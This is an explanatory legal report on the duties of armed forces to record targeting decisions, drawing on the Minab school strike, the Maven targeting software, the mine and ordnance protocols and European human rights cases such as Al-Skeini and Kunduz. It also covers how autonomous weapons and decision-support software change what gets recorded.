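# Legal Duties to Record Military Decisions and Accountability for Autonomous Systems

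## What a record of a military decision is, and who uses it

Armed forces document much of what they decide and do. A record is information about a military decision or action, in any medium, kept so that others can consult it later. Examples include a signed order, the sound of a radio call, the video from an aircraft's camera and a file that a missile battery's computer writes automatically. Most records help planners prepare the next operation by showing, for example, whether a bridge fell and how many bombs remain. When an attack kills people it should not have killed, investigators, courts and parliaments also use records to work out who knew what when the decision was made. Their only other evidence is whatever remains at the site and the accounts of witnesses, who forget and may want to protect their careers.

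Treaties, national records laws and military orders oblige armed forces to make and keep some of this material. These rules mostly assume that a person chose the target and can explain the choice afterwards, but software now does part of the choosing. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System program to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A lawyer can ask an analyst why one building ranked above another, but an account of the program's ranking exists only if its makers arranged for one.

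### The papers of one air strike

Suppose US analysts come to believe a building outside a town is a weapons store, and an aircraft bombs it some days later. This example uses the American names for the documents, but allied air forces keep similar records.

The first record is the target file, which an intelligence analyst opens once someone has proposed the building as a target. The file is a set of linked web pages in a central database. Over the following days, analysts add imagery, a description of what the building does, the exact point to hit and any restrictions, such as a ban on certain munitions. Specialists from other intelligence agencies may check whether the analysts have understood the building correctly, though this step is optional. A board then checks the target against the commander's objectives, the laws of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict) and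 the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire). Other staff maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and similar places. A reviewer can learn from the file what the analysts believed, what evidence they relied on and how old it was.

The age of the evidence became the central issue after a strike on the first day of the Iran campaign hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International indicating that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the press had reported that a preliminary US military finding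 held the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data.

Accounts differ on what the staff could have known. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Four months later, three unnamed sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). To settle this, an investigator would look in the target file to see whether an alert appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed it.

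Weapons specialists next choose a bomb and a fuze, and certified staff use a fixed method to estimate how many civilians the explosion would probably kill or injure. The commander must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the defence secretary or the president makes that judgement instead.

A military lawyer attached to the command gives legal advice. The advice may be a written opinion, a tick on a form or a remark in a meeting, and its usefulness to a reviewer depends heavily on which of these it is. The commander then approves the targets by signing a prioritised list, and a tasking order assigns the aircraft and the weapon. These documents show who gave approval and when.

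On the day of an air strike, staff in the operations centre keep a strike log of who cleared the attack, when the bomb left the aircraft and what the crew reported. The aircraft's sensors record video, and the crew write a mission report after landing. The video shows a reviewer roughly what the crew saw of the target building and anyone near it, within the camera's limits.

Analysts then assess the damage. Their first report, due an hour or two after information arrives, often relies on a single source and records little more than a hit or a miss. A fuller report follows within hours and estimates whether the building can still serve its purpose. Both should include any harm to civilians that the analysts detect. Analysts usually leave the entry blank when they have no data, so a blank is not evidence that nobody died. Finally, the unit writes an after-action report on what it planned, what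 happened and what it should change. This report is the easiest to read, but the unit writes it already knowing the outcome.

Many strikes are less fully documented. When a crew spots a target during a flight, one aircraft can find, identify and attack it after a much shorter approval process, and the file may hold far less detail. Most of the evidence then has to come from the log, the radio traffic and the video.

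### Recording, reporting and investigating

Recording means routinely capturing what happens, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Reporting means alerting the chain of command to a possible problem, as when a pilot tells the operations centre that children ran out of the building. Investigating means gathering evidence to establish the facts and decide what should follow. International guidelines from 2019 on investigating breaches of the laws of war treat recording as the basis for reporting and investigating. A force can still do one without the others. For example, it can film every strike without reviewing the footage, or open an investigation with only people's recollections as evidence.

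Recollections can be badly wrong. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending, and some remembered a military transponder signal. But the computer readouts showed a civilian signal, and another US ship confirmed that the airliner was climbing (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, 2020).

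Between a report and a full investigation, US commands carry out a civilian harm assessment to determine whether an operation more likely than not harmed civilians. This work depends on staff and on data they can retrieve later. The Pentagon's centre for this work shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department also stopped building a data platform for civilian harm, which stalled work on a central repository. Commands need such a repository to find old records. In late 2024, for example, the US command for Africa was working out how to investigate reports about events more than five years old.

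A legal duty to create records, which requires someone to document a decision, is easily confused with a duty to keep them, which forbids losing or destroying records that exist. If a commander approves a strike by telephone and nobody notes the reason, the force may have breached a duty to create a record, but not the duty to keep one, because no record exists. If a clerk later deletes the cockpit video, the clerk breaches the duty to keep records, even if no rule required the aircraft to film.

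Software widens the gap between these duties. A program may compute millions of intermediate values before making a recommendation, and it normally discards them when the calculation ends. A rule against destroying documents does not obviously cover values that were never saved as documents.

### When software proposes or selects the target

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The two differ in whether a person or the system takes the final step, and the same image-recognition software could be used in either. Both change the records of a strike, but autonomous weapons change them more.

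| Document | With a decision-support system | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Target file | Remains, but may hold a machine's ranking in place of an analyst's reasons | No file on the particular target; a general description of what the weapon may attack |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Remains; software may supply the population data | Covers an area and a period, since nobody knows the exact point of impact |
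| Legal advice | Remains; the lawyer may see only the program's summary | Concerns the weapon and the conditions of its use |
| Approval | Remains, possibly as a click | Becomes a decision to activate the weapon |
| Strike log | Remains; the program can add its own entries | Depends on what the weapon itself logs |
| Sensor video | Remains | Exists only if the weapon transmits it or someone recovers the memory |
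| Damage assessment | Remains | May have to begin by finding out what the weapon hit |
| After-action report | Remains; staff can describe what they saw on screen | No operator can explain the choice of target |

Even if all the documents survive, they may not show why a decision was made. Semafor reports that Maven, which draws some of its data from large language models, lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, condensing hours or days of work into minutes. Staff who spend a day on a target leave drafts, emails and objections, but a few minutes of work in Maven leaves only clicks. A log can time those clicks to the second without recording the reasons for them.

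AI is also speeding up the work of protecting civilians. According to the Department of War, staff in one army exercise needed 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian surroundings when they used an AI assistant linked to Maven. The department's report does not include a comparable figure for errors.

For an autonomous weapon, the log becomes the main evidence of an engagement, meaning a single use of force from selection to effect. A log is a time-stamped record that a machine makes automatically of its inputs, states, outputs and contacts with people. In the *Vincennes* case, investigators could use the readouts to correct the crew's account because the readouts preserved a signal that the ship had received. People had judged the aircraft to be hostile, and investigators could question them about that judgement. When a weapon makes that judgement, it does so through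 machine reasoning, the internal processing that leads from inputs to an output, and a log of inputs and outputs doesn't record that processing.

People outside the armed forces often cannot tell whether software played any part in a military decision. Shabibi (2026) points out in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Working with the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by about a third. The US government had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. Without a record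 of which strikes used the software, nobody outside the armed forces can separate its effect from that of other changes.

### Who reads the record

Accountability means having to answer for conduct to someone who can examine it and impose consequences. The consequences may be criminal, disciplinary, civil or political, depending on who examines the conduct.

A commander is usually the first to look into what happened. Commanders can order an administrative investigation, a non-criminal inquiry into whether someone broke the rules or a system failed, and can then reprimand people, remove them from their posts or change the procedure. If the facts suggest a crime, military police take over. They secure the evidence and question suspects but do not impose punishment, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

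The prosecutor needs more from the record than anyone else, because a criminal case depends on what a particular person knew and intended. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes commits an offence by failing to prevent or punish them, so the reports the commander received become evidence. A criminal court or court martial can convict and imprison, and a civil court can order compensation. An international court can hold a state responsible for breaches by its armed forces, and proof that those forces carried out an unlawful attack may be enough, even if nobody can identify the officer at fault.

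Parliaments can impose political accountability by questioning ministers, calling witnesses, refusing funding and changing the law. After Minab, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon demanding an explanation. Livingstone reports that days later more than 120 House Democrats asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. That is a yes-or-no question, but the answer can come only from the Pentagon's own records, and such letters cannot compel a reply. A public inquiry, typically led by a judge, often can compel witnesses and documents. It publishes its findings but cannot convict anyone, so its effect comes through resignations, reforms and prosecutions that others bring.

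### An open question in Australia

Legislation requires Australia's defence department to record its decision-making, but with the growing use of AI "the manner of records must be considered", write Devitt and colleagues for the country's defence science agency. They think the existing legal requirements will probably extend to decisions made by AI. They leave open what such a record should contain, though it could represent the systems involved, the chain of causes, and the people and machines that took part.

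Their report presents the views of workshop participants and is not official policy. The workshop was held in Canberra over three days from 30 July 2019, and 104 people from 45 organisations attended. The organisers encouraged participants to put forward ideas even if they did not believe them. Devitt and Copeland (2021) noted in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Australia had not adopted a framework for governing AI specifically in its defence organisation.

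Participants argued that the department should retain a system's data, training, tests, decision-making models and actions, in a form auditors can understand, so that organisations can "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome. They accepted that parts of an AI's decision may stay opaque, as parts of a human's do. Devitt and colleagues leave the organisations that certify or buy the system to decide how much explanation to require. The workshop did not settle whether the developer, the user or the AI itself would have to produce the evidence.

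## Duties to record under the laws of war

The laws of war contain several express duties to record information about weapons that stay dangerous after a battle and people who fall into an enemy's hands. No treaty imposes a general duty to record why a force attacked a target. Lawyers who believe such a duty exists have to derive it from other duties, chiefly the duty to investigate possible war crimes.

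### Duties that treaties state outright

Two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, require forces to record what they leave on the battlefield. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) governs mines, booby-traps and similar devices on land. It has been in force since 3 December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to its entry in the UN treaty register, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Protocol V (adopted in 2003) covers other explosive ordnance, such as shells, bombs and grenades. The duties to record information about people come from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949.

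| Subject | Who records | Required contents | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and booby-traps that troops lay directly | The party that lays them | Position relative to at least two reference points; perimeter; type, number and fuse; date and time of laying | Exact position of each mine "whenever feasible"; each booby-trap individually, without qualification |
| Mines that arrive by artillery, missile or aircraft | The party that uses them | Area, usually by the coordinates of its corners; number and types; date and time; self-destruction periods | The location may be an estimate |
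| Other explosive ordnance, whether used or abandoned | States party and parties to the conflict | Information on the use or abandonment | "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable" |
| Enemy wounded, sick and dead | The party that holds them | Details that help to identify the person, with the date and place of capture or death and the wound or cause of death | "as soon as possible"; the listed details "if possible" |
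| Prisoners of war | The state that holds them, through an information bureau | Identity, transfers, releases, escapes, hospital admissions and deaths | Within the shortest possible period; personal details so far as the bureau has them |
| Civilians in custody | The state that holds them, through the same kind of bureau | Identity, the measures taken, transfers, releases and deaths | Only for internment, assigned residence or custody of more than two weeks |

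The strictest rule applies to mines that a force scatters from a distance. *Amended Protocol II* prohibits their use unless the force records them, so using them without a record is unlawful. Parties must keep all their mine records, with copies at a level of command high enough to keep the records safe. Once active hostilities end, they must use the records to protect civilians and share them with the other side and the UN Secretary-General. A party may withhold some of the information for security reasons while either side's forces remain on the other's territory.

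The protocol defines the purpose of recording as gathering "all available information facilitating the location" of the weapons. A complete minefield record therefore shows what troops laid, where and when, but can omit who ordered it and why. The mines may also have been moved since they were recorded. Australian forces in Vietnam recorded the mines in a barrier minefield, but the enemy dug many of them up and used them in ambushes. An Australian officer gave this example at a 2012 meeting of experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Identifying and Addressing Challenges to Implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (2013) summarises the discussion.

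Under Article 4 of Protocol V, as published in the UK government's *Protocol V* (2023), parties record ordnance so that people can warn civilians and quickly mark, clear or destroy what failed to explode. A voluntary technical annex suggests noting the areas a force targeted and the approximate number and type of munitions it used there.

The qualifying words in Article 4 leave room for dispute. At the 2012 meeting, Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces argued that no state could expect soldiers to record details under enemy fire. France had exempted infantry weapons from recording, including mortars under 81 mm, though its troops still had to note at least the area of the fighting. Most of the experts thought a blanket exemption was incompatible with the article, because a force could at least record the general location, the type of munition and the number of rounds.

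Even this express duty has had only a modest effect. The official who reviewed national reports under the protocol found "a low level of implementation", according to the ICRC. Some governments had reported only on unexploded munitions in their own territory, and others only on their training exercises. Yet many armed forces already had much of the required information, because computerised artillery systems record it automatically.

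The Geneva Conventions require these records mainly so that families can learn what happened to a relative, but some also restrain the captor. The commander of a prisoner-of-war camp must keep a record of disciplinary punishments, which outside inspectors may read. If a guard kills or seriously injures a prisoner, the captor must hold an official inquiry and take witness statements. These duties protect people in a warring party's power. An air force that bombs a building in enemy territory holds neither the survivors nor the bodies, so the duties do not require it to record whom it killed.

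The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property comes closest to requiring a state to give reasons for an attack. A state that withdraws the immunity of a site under "special protection" must inform an international official in writing and state its reasons. Very few sites have that status, and the duty applies to the withdrawal of immunity, whether or not an attack follows. No treaty contains an equivalent duty for an ordinary weapons store or command post.

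### What Additional Protocol I presupposes

Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the main treaty rules on attacks in wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The protocol's articles on attacks do not require record-keeping. But several of its provisions make sense only if people have certain information, and some make sense only if others can examine that information afterwards.

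Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before troops receive it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need technical descriptions and test results to know how the weapon performs, but the article does not require the state to record or publish its conclusion. Even a thorough review covers only the weapon's expected uses, so it cannot explain why the weapon hit a particular house. A review of an autonomous weapon may also become outdated when engineers change the software, and later readers can detect this only if the reviewers recorded which version they examined.

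Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose methods that minimise civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. If it becomes apparent during the operation that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

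These rules presuppose identifiable people who had information and formed an expectation before the weapon struck. Suppose a commander reasonably expects two civilian deaths, but forty people die because several families moved into the building overnight. The death toll alone does not make the attack unlawful. Another commander may approve an attack expecting a massacre, but the bomb fails to explode and hurts nobody. To judge either case, an investigator needs evidence of what the commander believed beforehand, but Article 57 does not require anyone to preserve it.

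Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. It presupposes that the commander tells the adviser the relevant facts, but it does not require either to write anything down.

Article 86 requires states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to suppress other breaches that result from a failure to act. It is also a treaty basis for command responsibility, which depends on what information superiors had about a subordinate's breach. Establishing that responsibility therefore requires someone to prove later that the information reached them.

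Article 87 comes closer to a duty to document, because it requires states to make commanders report breaches to the competent authorities. But the report may be oral, and a commander has to notice a breach before reporting it, so a strike that everyone involved believes was lawful will not be reported under Article 87.

### The argument for an implied duty

These provisions supply the material for an argument that states must record attack decisions even though no article requires it:

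1. States must investigate possible war crimes by their forces and suppress other violations.
2. The lawfulness of an attack depends on what the person who decided on it knew and expected.
3. Often nobody can establish this later without a record made at the time.
4. States must therefore record their attack decisions.

The duty to investigate has good support, although the treaties seldom use the word "investigate". Each Geneva Convention requires states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches and bring them before a court, which they can hardly do without investigating. Additional Protocol I adds certain unlawful attacks to the list of grave breaches. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that states outside the protocol must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their forces. Human rights law, where it applies, can require more. The law is much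 less clear about how to investigate. The Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* describes the obligations in the laws of war as implicit and notes the lack of detailed standards.

States must suppress violations that are not crimes, but they have more freedom in how they do so and can use discipline, training or new procedures. The Geneva Academy's presentation emphasises administrative investigations for these violations and gives a weapon malfunction as an example of a systemic problem. A software fault in an autonomous weapon could similarly lead to an unlawful attack without anyone having committed a crime. Investigators would then need technical records to find the fault, even if no prosecutor opened a case.

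The duty to investigate arises when someone alleges or suspects a violation, but a force has to record a decision before it knows whether anyone will complain. The duty to investigate therefore supports a duty to record only if it includes a duty to prepare for investigations. Most experts at the 2012 meeting accepted a similar step for explosive ordnance. They agreed that states must set up recording procedures in peacetime to be able to comply during a war, though one expert insisted that the obligation began only with military operations. The majority's position had a firmer legal basis than the argument for recording attack decisions, because Article 11 of Protocol V expressly requires states to issue suitable instructions and procedures.

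The premise about knowledge and expectation fits Article 57 well, but some rules do not depend on anyone's state of mind. A force that scatters mines without recording them breaks the law whatever its commander believed. Where expectations count, the commander's private reasoning may matter less than the information available. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from that information. An investigator applying this test needs the imagery, intelligence reports and casualty estimates that the commander had. A recording duty based on the premise would therefore give that material priority over a written statement of reasons.

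Investigators can sometimes recover the facts without a record. Commanders, analysts and lawyers can testify, and courts convict people on testimony. But witnesses can be honestly mistaken, as the crew of the *Vincennes* were when they said the airliner was descending. Satellite images can show how a building looked on a given date, as they did for the school in Minab, but not which image an analyst opened.

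People outside the armed forces can document much of the harm. The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) describes how monitors should verify deaths. The minimum data include the place and date, the number of people killed or injured, the cause and the alleged perpetrator, while the intended target or reason for the incident is listed only as desirable. Such work can start an official inquiry, as in Iraq, where information from UN monitors prompted the US-led coalition to investigate an incident. The lessons helped the coalition reduce civilian casualties during the fighting in Mosul. But monitors can rarely find out what the attacker believed.

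The attacker's own evidence matters more in a remote strike, because a drone's crew may be on another continent and unable to search the building afterwards, as infantry sometimes can. CIVIC (2023), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, argues that states using remote methods must have a way to assess the legality and effects of their strikes, and must investigate afterwards where necessary. The premise that a record is often essential is therefore stronger for remote strikes, and stronger still when a weapon selects the target, because no witness can describe how it did so.

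Combat limits what a force can record. At the 2012 meeting, Colonel Jim Burke of the Irish Defence Forces said that after a major engagement it might be possible to say only how many grenades troops had used in a particular map square. An official from another country said that situation reports gave the general area and the type and amount of munitions, and that more detail would be a significant burden. These limits are a good reason not to demand a written explanation for every shot, but a much weaker reason for keeping no record of a strike that a headquarters planned over several days. British policy, for example, required staff to keep a folder for each deliberate target, containing the intelligence and a target summary, and retain it for audit, while troops who called in fire during combat reported afterwards.

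An implied recording duty is harder to reconcile with the treaty texts. States wrote express duties to record mines, ordnance, prisoners, punishments in prison camps and specially protected cultural sites, but included no such duty in the detailed rules on attacks they agreed in 1977. The natural inference is that they did not intend to create one. Defenders of an implied duty can reply that most of the express duties serve mine clearance and family tracing, so they are weak evidence of what the drafters thought investigations would need. That may explain the omission, but it does not show that states consented to a further obligation.

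Many forces keep targeting records, but this practice alone does not settle whether the law requires them. A custom becomes law only if states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Sonnex told the 2012 meeting that British policy on recording ordnance went beyond the legal requirements and rested partly on strategic, political and security considerations. Burke gave a practical reason for keeping such records, which is that a force benefits from knowing what it fired, when and where, particularly if it hits the wrong target or its own troops and an investigation follows.

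The argument therefore supports a narrower duty than the one it concludes that states have. A state that could easily keep records of planned strikes but keeps none probably breaches its duty to investigate, because it has made serious investigation impossible. If it keeps the intelligence, the casualty estimate and the approval, it probably does not breach that duty merely by omitting a statement of reasons.

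### Guideline 1

The most direct international guidance on recording operations is not binding. The Geneva Academy began a project on military investigations in 2014, and the ICRC joined it in 2017. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law) describes the resulting 16 guidelines and their detailed commentary. Senior government lawyers, military lawyers, academics and civil society organisations took part in the project's five expert meetings.

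Guideline 1 recommends recording as good practice but does not present it as a treaty obligation. It uses the word "should", where a binding rule would use "must" or "shall". This caution fits the weaknesses in the argument for an implied duty. A critic could use the guideline to show that a force fell short of good practice, although a prosecutor could not charge an officer with breaching it.

The guideline applies only as far as recording is feasible. In a rule about protecting civilians from mines, *Amended Protocol II* defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, considering humanitarian and military needs. Under that definition, the guideline may require very different things of the same force on the same day. Its headquarters can save successive versions of a target file, while a patrol under fire may only be able to make a short radio report and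 write down the rest later.

The Geneva Academy gives operation planning and after-action reviews as examples of the information a force should record routinely. Planning papers show what the staff believed before anyone knew the result. Reviews add what people learned afterwards, such as a weapon fault or the presence of civilians nobody had seen. Routine recording matters most when an allegation arises months later about a strike the force had considered a success.

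The commentary to Guideline 1 treats retention as the remaining task for records that equipment generates automatically, so in practice the duty to create a record becomes a duty to keep it. For example, once an aircraft's camera has recorded video, the force only has to prevent its deletion.

That approach works for a camera because it produces video even if no one has thought about investigations. It works less well for targeting software, which normally discards its intermediate values. The records a force can retain depend on what it specified the program would save when it ordered the software.

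At the 2012 meeting, Madiot suggested that states consider requiring an automatic recorder on every new weapon. The proposal concerned the clearance of unexploded ordnance, so the recorder might need to save only the time, place and type of munition. Explaining a weapon's choice of target would also require saved sensor data and information about the weapon's software.

### Express duties that already reach autonomous systems

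The recording duties in Amended Protocol II and Protocol V apply to the party that uses the munition, usually whether a pilot, a remote operator or a computer released it. Some autonomous systems therefore already fall under express recording duties.

The clearest example is a drone that scatters mines. The protocol counts mines dropped from an aircraft as remotely delivered, and the force must record their estimated area, number and types, the time of laying and the self-destruction periods. If the drone chooses where to release them while out of radio contact, nobody at headquarters has this information, so the drone has to log it and the log has to reach the force. A drone that regularly lost its log would leave unrecorded mines, which the protocol prohibits. Reviewers applying Article 36 should therefore reject a minelaying system that cannot report where its mines fell. This is one of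 the few cases in which existing treaty law makes a machine's log a condition of using a weapon.

Stricter rules apply to a ground robot that places mines directly. The force must measure the minefield from reference points and, whenever feasible, record the exact position of each mine. If the robot uses satellite navigation and places every mine itself, the force would usually lack the good excuse for an incomplete map that a soldier working in the dark might have.

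Other cases depend on definitions written before such machines existed. A drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a vehicle approaches could count as a mine, since the definition covers a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode because of a vehicle's proximity. The definition fits poorly if the drone instead takes off and attacks the vehicle from the air. A time bomb left by a robot may fall outside the protocol's category for such bombs, which covers only "manually-emplaced" devices. If so, the weaker recording duty in Protocol V probably applies.

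Protocol V already covers the bombs and missiles that an autonomous weapon fires, including those that fail to explode. The practical limits on recording may also be different for a machine. France exempted infantry weapons because soldiers under fire could not be expected to take notes and those weapons had no automatic recorders available. A computer that already calculates its position can save it during combat. The duty to record "to the maximum extent possible" should therefore require more recording for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle section.

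Such a record can help clearance teams. When a Storm Shadow cruise missile failed to reach its target in Libya, the British recorded the failure and immediately told clearance agencies, and British personnel accompanied the clearance team on the ground. An operator who loses contact with an autonomous munition might know only where it was launched and how far it could have flown. Unless the munition sends back its position, the clearance team may have a very large area to search.

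The word "target" can refer to different points in these records. Daniel Eriksson of the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining told the 2012 meeting that forces may record the intended point at take-off, a revised point during the flight, the actual point or the point that analysts identify afterwards. According to the ICRC summary, there was no common understanding of which one clearance teams should receive. An autonomous weapon that searches an area has no precise target point at take-off, so the force must rely on the weapon's own log or a later damage assessment.

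All these duties help people find dangerous munitions. A record can fully satisfy them without including the image that the weapon matched to a target, the confidence of the match or any objects the weapon rejected. The duties do not apply to a decision-support system that proposes a target, since the system does not lay a mine or fire a shell. They fall on the force that uses the munition, and its records need not mention the system.

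States have begun work on a new agreement on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted by consensus in September 2026 a report with possible elements of an instrument, but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the instrument's "elaboration". Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports, and the United States and Russia remained reluctant to accept binding rules.

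## The human rights duty to investigate, and what courts do when records are missing

Unlike the laws of war, human rights law gives relatives a court where they can complain that a state investigated a death badly. In Europe this is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 states party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Its case law sets out in more detail than any treaty what evidence a state must gather after its forces kill someone, and what follows if that evidence is missing.

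### How the right to life came to require an investigation

Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life and does not mention investigations. The European Court of Human Rights read the duty to investigate into it in McCann v United Kingdom (1995), after British soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The court reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by the state would achieve little if nobody could review whether a killing was lawful. It found the Gibraltar inquest adequate, but held by ten votes to nine that poor planning and control of the operation had breached the right to life. In later cases the duty to investigate became a separate obligation, which a state can breach even if nobody proves that the killing was unlawful.

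The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), restated what makes an investigation effective. It must be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified, and identifying and, where appropriate, punishing those responsible. The judges look at four criteria together:

- Independence: the investigators should have no hierarchical or institutional link to the people implicated, and should be independent in practice.
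- Thoroughness: they must take all reasonable steps to secure evidence, and where necessary examine how the operation was planned and controlled as well as who fired.
- Promptness: delay lets evidence decay and makes the authorities look complicit.
- Openness: relatives must have enough access to protect their interests, though not an automatic right to see sensitive files.

A weakness on one criterion does not necessarily mean that a state has breached the duty. The duty is also one of means, not result, so a state that makes a proper effort has complied even if it fails to find the answer. In a war, investigators may have to accept delays and less effective methods, but the state must still do everything reasonable.

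The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, finds a similar duty in that treaty. Its non-binding 2018 general comment adds that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify military targets.

### Basra and Kunduz

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), considered the deaths of six Iraqi civilians in and around Basra in 2003, when Britain was an occupying power. Four died of gunshot wounds, a boy drowned after soldiers allegedly forced him into a river, and a hotel receptionist, Baha Mousa, died in British custody. The relatives complained only about the investigations. The judges found that Britain had breached its duty to investigate in every case except Mousa's, which by then had led to a public inquiry.

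In three of the cases, the inquiry stayed entirely within the military chain of command and consisted of taking statements from the soldiers involved. In another, the soldier who had fired was questioned so late that the judges saw a high risk of contaminated evidence. The army had paperwork on these deaths, but much of it was the soldiers' own account, with little else to check it against.

The evidence was better in the Kunduz case. On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a base under German command. The insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. The base commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., watched the scene on a video feed from an aircraft. His staff called an informant at least seven times, and the informant repeatedly confirmed that only insurgents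 were present. To obtain two American F-15s, the colonel falsely declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but he refused, and at 1.49 a.m. they dropped two 500-pound bombs.

The bombs killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many others died. The German prosecutor thought about fifty people had probably been killed or injured, while the government made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured.

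The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. A war crimes charge required proof that the colonel had expected with certainty that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor accepted that the colonel had expected none. Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the investigation, and the judges unanimously found no breach. They gave great weight to recordings of the radio traffic and thermal images from the F-15s, which the authorities had secured immediately and which "could not be tampered with".

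Those recordings made up for obvious flaws in the investigation. The colonel's own subordinates made the first visit to the site, after the bodies were gone. He took part in some of the interviews, which the judges said he should not have done. But they saw no realistic risk that anyone could have contaminated the decisive evidence.

The thermal images were consistent with the colonel's belief but could not show that it was correct. That was enough because the criminal case depended on what he believed. According to the German government, people near the tankers appeared in the images as dots of heat, and the prosecutor noted that the pilots could not have told Taliban from civilians by their clothing. The investigation relied on the testimony of a captain for what the informant had said, and the captain was the only person present when the information came in.

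The European Court of Human Rights also concluded that the investigation had reliably established the "decision-making and target verification process" that led to the order. If an effective investigation of an air strike has to cover target verification, a state will find it much harder to conduct one when software verified the target and saved no record of doing so.

### Where the duty applies during fighting abroad

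The Convention protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which normally means its territory. Jurisdiction can extend abroad when a state controls an area or has authority over a person, such as a detainee. In Banković (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about a NATO air strike in Yugoslavia because bombing people did not by itself bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction.

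The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to the five-day war of August 2008 in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021). By eleven votes to six, the judges held that Russia had no jurisdiction over events during the active fighting, when enemy forces were fighting for control of territory in a "context of chaos". They therefore did not rule on whether Russian attacks during the fighting had breached the right to life. But they held that Russia still had to investigate the deaths, partly because the suspects were in Russia or in territory it controlled, beyond Georgia's reach. They found that Russia's investigations had not been prompt, effective or independent.

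Less than four weeks later, the Kunduz judgment extended the duty to a conflict outside Europe. The judges relied on what they called "special features" of the case rather than on Germany's decision to open an investigation, since relying on that decision might have discouraged other states from opening theirs. Both the laws of war and German law obliged Germany to investigate, and Afghan prosecutors could not act because Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers. States commonly keep such jurisdiction over troops they contribute to UN-authorised missions, so the reasoning could apply to many other operations.

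Several governments dispute the human rights duty to investigate. Germany accepted that the laws of war required an investigation but denied that the Convention applied. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom intervened on its side. They argued that the laws of war deliberately contain no duty to investigate every death in a conflict, and that a wider duty could make states less willing to join missions or open inquiries. Three of the 17 judges agreed that the Convention did not apply. Outside the European system, the United States and Israel deny that the Covenant binds them beyond their own territory.

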